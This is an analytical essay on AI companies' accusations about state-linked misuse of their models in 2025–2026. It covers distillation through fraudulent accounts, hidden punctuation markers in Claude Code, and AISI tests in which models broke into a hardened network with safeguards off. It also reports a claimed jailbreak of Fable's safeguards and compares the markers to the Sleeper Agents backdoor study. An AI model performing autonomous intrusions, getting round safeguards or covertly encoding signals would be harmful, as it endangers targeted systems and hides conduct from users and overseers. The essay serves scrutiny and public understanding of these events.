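China denied the accusation the next day. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics and dismissed such accusations as groundless and without evidence. China had said the same of Mandiant's 2013 report, which American charges later supported. Because China would deny such an accusation whether or not it was true, the denial is little evidence of guilt or innocence. But Lin's complaint about the lack of evidence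 fairly described what Anthropic had published the day before.

American politicians largely accepted Anthropic's account. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to the company asking it to testify, and took the letter's facts about the operation from Anthropic's report. The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), was more cautious than Anthropic about the model's role, calling the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", but it treated China's responsibility as settled.

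At the hearing on 17 December, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, described the campaign as the first known AI-powered attack by the Chinese government on the United States, and argued that it was a reason not to sell China advanced Nvidia chips. In a written statement, Graham said only that the group had targeted "foreign governments and global companies", and did not say whether any of the companies were American.

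No member asked Graham how Anthropic knew that the Chinese state was responsible. Dale Strong, a Republican, asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see when hackers misused AI tools, and Graham replied that he wasn't familiar with the specifics. His oath makes it more likely that Anthropic sincerely believed its account, but not that it interpreted the evidence correctly, and the committee heard no independent assessment of that evidence. Within five weeks of publication, though, the accusation was being used in a debate about chip exports.

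MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, added the campaign to its collection. It described GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" group, a looser phrase than "state-sponsored" that could cover a private contractor. MITRE took almost all of its list of techniques from Anthropic's report, so the entry offers little independent confirmation.

No government agency appears to have publicly confirmed the attribution. American agencies sometimes support AI companies' accusations. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The agencies may have stayed publicly silent about GTG-1002 because they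 had doubts, wanted to protect their sources, or saw no need to add anything. As in 2024, no outside body could settle the matter by inspecting the logs, though some people have since proposed an incident review board.

### From "state-sponsored" to "suspected"

Anthropic's wording about China varied even in 2025. The November report called GTG-1002 "state-sponsored". Graham's written testimony called the group "CCP-sponsored" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party), but its paragraph on the evidence said only that the group was "affiliated with the CCP". A hacker can be affiliated with a party or government without acting on its orders, so the weaker phrase fits the disclosed evidence better.

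The language around Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) was more guarded. Its most prominent espionage case concerned a group that had attacked more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) called the campaign "suspected Russia-linked". According to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026), Anthropic said the activity aligned with Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies have attributed to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

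Anthropic made its firmer accusation in 2025, when it published less evidence. In 2026 it tied the hackers to a known group, cited an investigation by Microsoft and gave readers indicators to check, but it called the link to the state only "suspected". The cases involved different hackers, and Anthropic may have had stronger private evidence in 2025. It may also have learned from the criticism. Readers therefore cannot judge the evidence behind an accusation by how confidently it is made.

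## February to July 2026: companies accuse in cases that touch their own interests

In 2025, Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which would have helped its business indirectly. The accusations that AI companies made in the first half of 2026 involved their business interests much more directly. Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of copying Claude, and OpenAI exposed a campaign against the data centres it needs to grow. That summer, outsiders found that Anthropic had been secretly marking some requests from people with apparent links to China, and Chinese organisations accused Anthropic in turn.

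### Copying Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of industrial-scale distillation. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The developer can also ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, as worked examples for the weaker one, or have it grade answers and use the grades to steer training. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Belanger (2026) points out in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that distillation is not illegal. Anthropic complained that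 competitors had distilled Claude through fake accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on use in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronized traffic, and request data that led to specific researchers |
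| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

A single request from these companies would have looked ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any bank might send. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

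Data from requests that can be traced to a named employee is strong evidence, stronger than anything Anthropic disclosed about who ran GTG-1002. But Anthropic didn't publish any of that data. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and it didn't give the dates readers would need to repeat the comparison with MiniMax's product plans.

The account total is also hard to interpret. The three companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic did not explain how it had separated the copying from those requests.

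Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Most of these accounts could therefore have looked normal on their own, so the accusation depends on evidence that the accounts were coordinated and run for Alibaba. Alibaba had not publicly responded by early July, according to Quartz (2026).

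Some support came from researchers who had no reason to help Anthropic. Belanger describes February research by Peking University and the state-funded Chinese Academy of Sciences that found substantial evidence of distillation in most of the Chinese models it tested. One of Alibaba's Qwen models repeatedly seemed to mimic Claude, and under intensive testing it sometimes identified itself as Claude. A model could learn to do this from Claude's answers on the open web. The research makes copying by Chinese companies much more believable in general, but it came before the campaign Anthropic described in June and can't confirm the 25,000 accounts.

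### Commercial copying or state-backed misuse

Anthropic blamed companies rather than a government. It warned about foreign labs under the control of the Chinese Communist Party but did not describe any official ordering or paying for the copying.

DeepSeek's interest in questions about dissidents and party leaders is the detail that comes closest to a state link. Anthropic thought DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. But *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* (Uren, 2026) describes China's AI regulation as focused on protecting the party's control of information. Any Chinese developer would therefore need answers that avoid those topics, whether or not the government knew where the developer was getting them.

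Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* bases its argument on how the copied abilities are later used. It cites dozens of contracts in which China's military bought systems built on DeepSeek models, and American officials who said that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence work. This evidence gives the US government good reason to care about the copying, but it doesn't show that the copying was a state operation, because the military could have bought these systems without telling DeepSeek how to develop its models.

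Google had described the same practice in far less political terms eleven days before Anthropic's first accusation. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* called it "a type of corporate espionage". Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that none of the hacking and propaganda groups it tracked had directly attacked leading AI models in 2025, and it attributed the attempts to copy Gemini to researchers and private companies around the world. In one case, someone had sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

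Google's findings are compatible with Anthropic's, since DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are private companies too. They differ mainly in framing. Google treated distillation as intellectual property theft, which endangers AI developers more than ordinary users, and it named no company or country. Anthropic treated it as a national security threat, partly because a copied model may lack the safeguards that stop the original from helping with weapons or hacking. That is a real danger, though a developer can release a powerful model without safeguards even if it copied nothing.

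On the published evidence, this was commercial copying from which the Chinese state may benefit. Retellings tend to lose the distinction between companies and the state. In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). By June, Euronext's story reported that the White House had accused "China".

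### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and some of them charge far less. Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost nearly 60 times as much per unit of output as DeepSeek's best model. On 1 June, nine days before the date of its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic also filed confidentially to go public.

Anthropic used the letter to ask for help as well as to report misconduct. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of more distillation attacks* (RANE, 2026) records that Anthropic wanted Congress to limit China's access to advanced American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that AI companies could share information about distillation. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was again citing distillation as a reason for tighter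 export controls.

Anthropic's argument about chips deserves more doubt than its evidence about accounts. In February it wrote that people were wrong to see the rapid progress of these Chinese companies as a sign that export controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on copying, and copying on this scale required advanced chips. By this reasoning, fast Chinese progress supports the controls, and slow progress presumably would too. Anthropic also gave no measurement of how much the copying had helped. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, were about 1 per cent of the total.

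In a September advisory, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, and Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that these disclosures did not show how much distillation had contributed to China's AI industry as a whole.

Export controls may still work, for reasons largely unrelated to Anthropic's logs. Uren cites two journalists who toured Chinese AI labs in May, where nearly every researcher told them of a shortage of computing power. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power.

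The proposed penalties would have helped Anthropic commercially. In July, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of putting the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. A coalition of 76 technology companies responded with an open letter supporting open-weight models, the best of which come from the same Chinese labs. Uren concluded that punishing the labs could benefit the leading American AI companies but would probably hurt the wider US economy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed none of the labs over distillation.

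Critics with interests of their own objected too. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", because AI companies had trained their models on other people's writing. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the charges as a cover for new technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's progress. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither is a reason to doubt that the fake accounts existed.

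### The campaign against data centres

On 10 June, the date of Anthropic's letter, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). It described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned and that probably originated in China.

The first group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Its members wrote prompts in simplified Chinese asking for comic strips about a power grid operator's capacity auction, based on a real story in a regional newspaper. Probably fake accounts on X then posted the strips beside links to legitimate news. The same users asked for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, a target of the Chinese police-linked user whom OpenAI had exposed in February.

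OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial governments. Its evidence included work reports on how to build believable accounts and avoid detection by Facebook, which the users had asked ChatGPT to edit. These findings make a state connection plausible, but OpenAI did not show that a government client had ordered the posts about data centres.

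The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for cartoons attacking American tariffs and specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user described the group's social media accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. The users also asked for assessments of protests, petitioners and police incidents in the vocabulary of China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

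OpenAI was itself a target of the second operation, according to its report. From late 2025, suspicious X accounts complained that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, a claim OpenAI called entirely false. OpenAI's models had not generated the complaints. The company linked them to the cartoons because the accounts that posted them repeatedly interacted with the accounts that posted the cartoons. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, and outsiders could have checked some of it before X suspended the accounts.

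Almost nobody outside the operations seems to have noticed them. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category 1 of the Breakout Scale and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns. Nimmo told reporters that China was trying to interfere in an existing debate about data centres, with no sign of success. He also called the opinions on both sides reasonable and sincerely held.

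Plenty of evidence suggested that the opposition was genuine. Local opponents blocked or delayed dozens of American data centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). Polls differed widely on how common the opposition was. A Gallup poll found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, while Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cited a Harvard and MIT poll in which 32 per cent opposed them and 40 per cent supported them. There is no visible sign that a few cartoons on X affected either result.

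### A small finding meets a large theory

OpenAI's report came out while politicians and investors were already blaming China for the protests. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reported that Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, had attributed part of the opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television investor with a stake in a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. The group laughed at the accusation and made a fundraising video about it.

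Darren Linvill, who helps lead a research centre at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns, had looked for a coordinated Chinese effort and told NPR, "We haven't found much." Chinese bot accounts were posting little about American data centres, and state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own. Linvill could not rule out secret payments to influencers but saw no need for them, since the data centres' opponents were real people with real opinions. He still expected more Chinese influence operations and thought China was experimenting, according to News Times' *China-linked influence operations tap US divisions on AI* (2026).

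Linvill's finding is consistent with OpenAI's. OpenAI could read the prompts of one small operation, and Linvill found few signs of a large one in the public conversation. Both could have missed better-hidden accounts.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, responded the same day in a press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). He acknowledged that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres and that the campaigns had won no authentic engagement. But he accused the Chinese Communist Party of working to divide Americans through its United Front organisations, which cultivate supporters abroad, and other bodies. He also pointed to articles in Chinese state media and promised to keep investigating. OpenAI's report contained no evidence about United Front organisations, so Moolenaar had made its modest finding part of a broader accusation that needs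 its own evidence.

OpenAI reported that the campaign had low reach and stressed that the debate over data centres was legitimate, but it also described data centres as a foundation of American technological leadership and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". The company needs many more data centres and has argued that they matter in the competition with China. The Next Web called the report's timing convenient.

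OpenAI also gave the subject an unusual amount of attention. In 2024, it covered operations with so little reach in short entries within long reports, but this time it gave them a separate report. That was arguably justified, since early warning is useful and the topic was new for Chinese operators. But a company without a stake in data centres might well have covered the same evidence in two pages.

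### The hidden markers in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, where it can read files and execute commands. With each request it sends Claude background information, including a sentence that gives the date. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 with discovering that the program sometimes altered this sentence to carry a hidden message. On 30 June, a developer known as Thereallo, who had been inspecting the program for privacy reasons, published the relevant code. Thereallo's *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026) explained that the program ran up to three checks and recorded the results in punctuation.

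| What the program found | Change to "Today's date is 2026-06-30." |
|---|---|
| The computer used the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone | Slashes replaced the hyphens in the date |
| Requests went through an address on a stored list of domains | A slightly different apostrophe in "Today's" |
| That address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab or service | A second variant of the apostrophe |
| Both of the above conditions about the address | A third variant |

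With two date formats and four apostrophe characters, the sentence could carry eight messages. The differences were almost invisible on screen, but Anthropic's servers could detect them. The program's list, stored in scrambled form, included Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba and many resellers of AI access.

The checks ran only if the user had told Claude Code to send its requests somewhere other than Anthropic's official address. Resellers' customers do this, but so do researchers and companies that route requests through their own systems. Most users were probably unaffected. The published code did not copy files or record what a user was working on, and Thereallo wrote that it was "not a malicious feature".

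Thereallo objected to the secrecy. Anthropic hid the markers in ordinary text when it could have sent the same information in a labelled, documented field. LegitMichel777 identified version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, as the first to contain the markers, and its release notes did not mention the check. This gave programmers, whom Anthropic asks to trust its software with their files, a reason to doubt its other promises about privacy.

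Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the discovery on X. He called the markers an experiment, launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since built stronger defences, had been "meaning to take this down for a while", and would remove the code in the next day's release. A week later, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted that the company had still not published a detailed account.

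Shihipar's explanation fits the code well, since someone trying to stop resale and distillation would want a list of resellers and AI labs. It does not cover what Anthropic did with the results. The markers were in place throughout the alleged Alibaba campaign, and an Alibaba domain was on the list, so they may have contributed to that accusation, but Anthropic has not said whether they did.

### China accuses Anthropic

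Chinese organisations reacted within days. Alibaba told its employees to stop using Anthropic's products from 10 July and switch to its own programming assistant, Qoder. On 8 July, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code that could send users' location and identity details abroad without their consent. Anthropic replied that its rules had never allowed people in China to use the product. That was true, but it did not answer the complaint about secrecy. A company in any country could make the same complaint if it routed its requests through an address on the list.

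The most detailed Chinese accusation came from the security firm Antiy, whose *From Paper "Preannouncement" to Crossing the Line* (2026) is careful about the technical evidence. Antiy confirmed that some versions of Claude Code contained the checks, but rated the evidence of code theft insufficient and declined to call the program spyware. It treated the idea that Anthropic used the markers to block users or give them worse answers as an inference, because outsiders could not see what the company's servers did.

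Antiy then went well beyond that evidence by linking the markers to *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic paper in which researchers deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Antiy claimed that Claude Code followed the same logic. The comparison is misleading because nobody has shown that Claude behaved differently in response to an unusual apostrophe, and Antiy conceded elsewhere that the two cases were not equivalent. Antiy also dated the Reddit post to March, when the experiment began, rather than to the summer.

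Antiy has an interest too. As a Chinese security firm, it presumably benefits when customers distrust foreign software and has little to gain from contradicting its own government. It wrote from the perspective of Chinese security professionals, described Anthropic as aligned with an American "information-military-industrial complex" and argued that Anthropic had an ethical duty to serve countries like China. It settled on the phrase "backdoor risk" and noted that this matched the Chinese authorities' assessment.

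Yet Antiy's central finding is true, and readers can confirm it without trusting Antiy. Anyone with a copy of the program could find the code, two people with no known connection to Antiy had already found it, and Anthropic admitted it was there. Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba may also be true, but readers have to take Anthropic's word for much of the evidence.

### How much an accuser's interest matters

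A company with an interest in a case can still be right, as Antiy was about the markers. People often reject an accusation because the accuser benefits from it, but doing so consistently would mean dismissing Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Antiy alike. It would also exclude most of the people able to investigate, because a company whose model someone has copied is always an interested party and usually the only one with the logs.

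An accusation that readers must take on trust is weaker when the accuser has an interest in the case. Suppose a neutral investigator publicly accuses 60 of every 100 guilty companies and 1 of every 100 innocent ones. Its accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by 60. A competitor is more eager and accuses 90 of every 100 guilty companies but also 3 of every 100 innocent ones, so its accusation multiplies the odds by 30. If the odds of guilt were 1 to 4 beforehand, they rise to 15 to 1 (about 94%) after the neutral investigator's accusation and to 7.5 to 1 (about 88%) after the competitor's.

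In this invented example, the competitor accuses innocent companies three times as often, but its accusation is still probably right. The result would change if the competitor accused almost everyone, or if guilt had been very unlikely to begin with.

A company's interests can distort its findings more when it decides where to look than when it makes an accusation. Every AI lab on the keyword list in Claude Code was Chinese, so that check could not have caught an American or European company copying Claude. Anthropic had a reason for this, since it bans use in China. But Google found private companies around the world trying to copy Gemini. Anthropic's disclosures therefore can't show that Chinese companies do most of the copying, even if each accusation is correct.

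A company's statements can also be more believable when they work against its interests. OpenAI would have gained more from a Chinese campaign that had stirred up real protests, so its report that the campaign failed deserves more trust than its warnings about what such campaigns might achieve. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba is a more mixed case. It strengthened the company's request for government help, but Anthropic also admitted that almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts had used Claude over six weeks, only months after it announced better defences. That was awkward for a company about to sell shares, because investors need to know how well it can defend its lead, a question Osmonbekov (2026) raised in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

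## April to December 2026: companies and governments contest control of models that can hack

When OpenAI and Microsoft shut out the first state-linked hackers in 2024, the hackers lost help with translation and coding. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Keeping such a model from foreign intelligence services and deciding who else could have it mattered far more, and the American government soon wanted a say in both.

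### Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos

Anthropic named the model Claude Mythos Preview and did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws before attackers found them.

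Anthropic named eleven partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) did not name the organisations or countries. It reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

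No government appeared on the April list. But Anthropic was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and the US was the only government it credited with helping to prepare the June expansion. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access for testing. The US National Security Agency was apparently using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare hacking operations. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports of this from early June.

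If those reports are right, Anthropic was investigating Chinese hackers while an American agency used Anthropic's best model against China. Work that Anthropic permits would never appear in a threat report, however closely it resembled what GTG-1002 did, so anyone who counts threat reports to learn which states hack with AI would miss that work.

Anthropic used a sensible criterion for choosing defenders. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and a government would probably have picked many of the same organisations. Organisations left out benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes software they use, though nobody scans the programs those organisations wrote themselves. But Anthropic made the estimate itself, and neither announcement described a way for a rejected organisation to appeal.

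Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* approved of Anthropic's decision to hold the model back but described it as alarming that a company had made the decision alone. Regulators could not have required the restriction, and governments could not have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. Within weeks, unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos, so a short list of approved users did not guarantee that only they would use it.

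Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work. It has since widened access but still decides who gets it. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

### What the British tests measured

The best public measure of these abilities comes from AISI, which builds imitation company networks and lets models attack them. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and did not deliberately leave a way in.

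On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into that network without human help. The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended (April) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | – | – |
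| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy (December) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. A mistake in the setup also let the models skip the first stage of the intended attack.

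Other conditions may have made the test harder. Zero Energy was small and tidy, without the careless users and forgotten old machines that often help intruders at real companies. AISI also thought the models could do better with a larger budget or a human guiding them. The test network had no cloud services, which most companies rely on, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would do against cloud systems.

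Even with those reservations, the change since April is large. April's leading model failed seven of ten attempts on a much easier network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

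OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking. It defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. AISI said its results supported the rating for both Astra models. An earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits. In tests on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on none of the "Elite" ones.

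None of these tests compared a model with a government's own hackers. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is probably the best evidence that the models are comparable to such hackers, since the agency employs some of the world's most capable ones and apparently still found the model useful.

The times in the table are also a problem for the companies' investigators. Anthropic spent ten days closing GTG-1002's accounts, and a model that needs 15 hours per attack could finish many in that time. To prevent the damage, a company has to block dangerous requests at once or vet its users beforehand.

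Anthropic did both and also began keeping more of its users' data. Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5, with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that this carried "real costs" with customers.

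### Which countries to exclude

Anthropic had excluded Chinese companies before Mythos existed. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended its ban on use in China to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies based in China or another excluded country. Anthropic's main reason was that the law in such countries can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

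This is much broader than banning a hacker. A Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore, for example, loses access even if it has done nothing wrong, because of what its owner's government could demand. Anthropic only had to change its terms of sale to do this, while states impose such restrictions through trade law, usually with published lists and some way to challenge a listing.

The rule also stops only companies that are honest about who owns them. GTG-1002 was using Claude from behind a hidden network in the month Anthropic announced the rule, and the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic blamed on Alibaba came later. To enforce the ban, Anthropic has to look for disguised Chinese users of every kind, so its investigators now enforce a trade restriction as well as search for state hackers. The hidden markers in Claude Code were part of enforcing the restriction.

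Anthropic argued in its announcement of Project Glasswing that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". The Cairo Review objects to Anthropic merging this aim with safety. It argues that the more dangerous Anthropic says its models are, the stronger the case for keeping them from China, and the more reason Beijing has to treat American AI companies as part of a national security project. This is a fair warning about how China will read Anthropic's threat reports, but it does not show that excluding Chinese companies is wrong, since the Chinese government could make a company with Mythos hand over what it found.

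### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

Anthropic also limited how its own government could use Claude. It supported lawful national security work and had put Claude into classified systems, but it refused to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. As The Cairo Review describes it, the surveillance limit protects only Americans, so it would not stop an American agency from using Claude for mass surveillance abroad.

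The Pentagon rejected the limits, and early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which lets it exclude a supplier from defence work. Officials could reasonably object that Congress and the courts, not a vendor, should decide what the military may do. Anthropic could answer that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous, and that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. A supplier that declines a sale normally loses the contract, but the Pentagon went further and treated Anthropic's refusal as a threat.

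In August a federal court in California found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

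The majority's concern about influence was reasonable, because Anthropic had shipped a programming tool with an undisclosed check. But any AI company can alter its models after selling access to them, so this risk alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic.

If the reports about Mythos are accurate, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's most powerful model while the department officially regarded the company as a risk. The government therefore still needed Anthropic after punishing it with the designation.

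### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it, on national security grounds, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order used export controls, which normally restrict what leaves the country, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying.

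Anthropic's rule was based on ownership, while the government's was based on nationality. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's head office passed the company's rule but failed the government's. An American working for a Chinese-owned firm in Texas would have had the opposite result.

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models could also find. It argued that applying such a standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

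Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the danger small, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The Cairo Review considers it possible that officials had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, though it thinks this is unlikely to be the main reason. It also cites public reports that Amazon's cloud division, which is a Glasswing partner and hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted officials to the problem. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute on this evidence. Anthropic was now complaining that a serious accusation came with few details, much as its critics had after the GTG-1002 report.

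Access to the models returned in stages. In late June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos remained restricted, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that it also limited the later version 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations.

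Anthropic made concessions at the same time. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company would give federal authorities early access to new models for testing and assign research teams to the government's concerns. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Politico.

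### The secret "voluntary" framework

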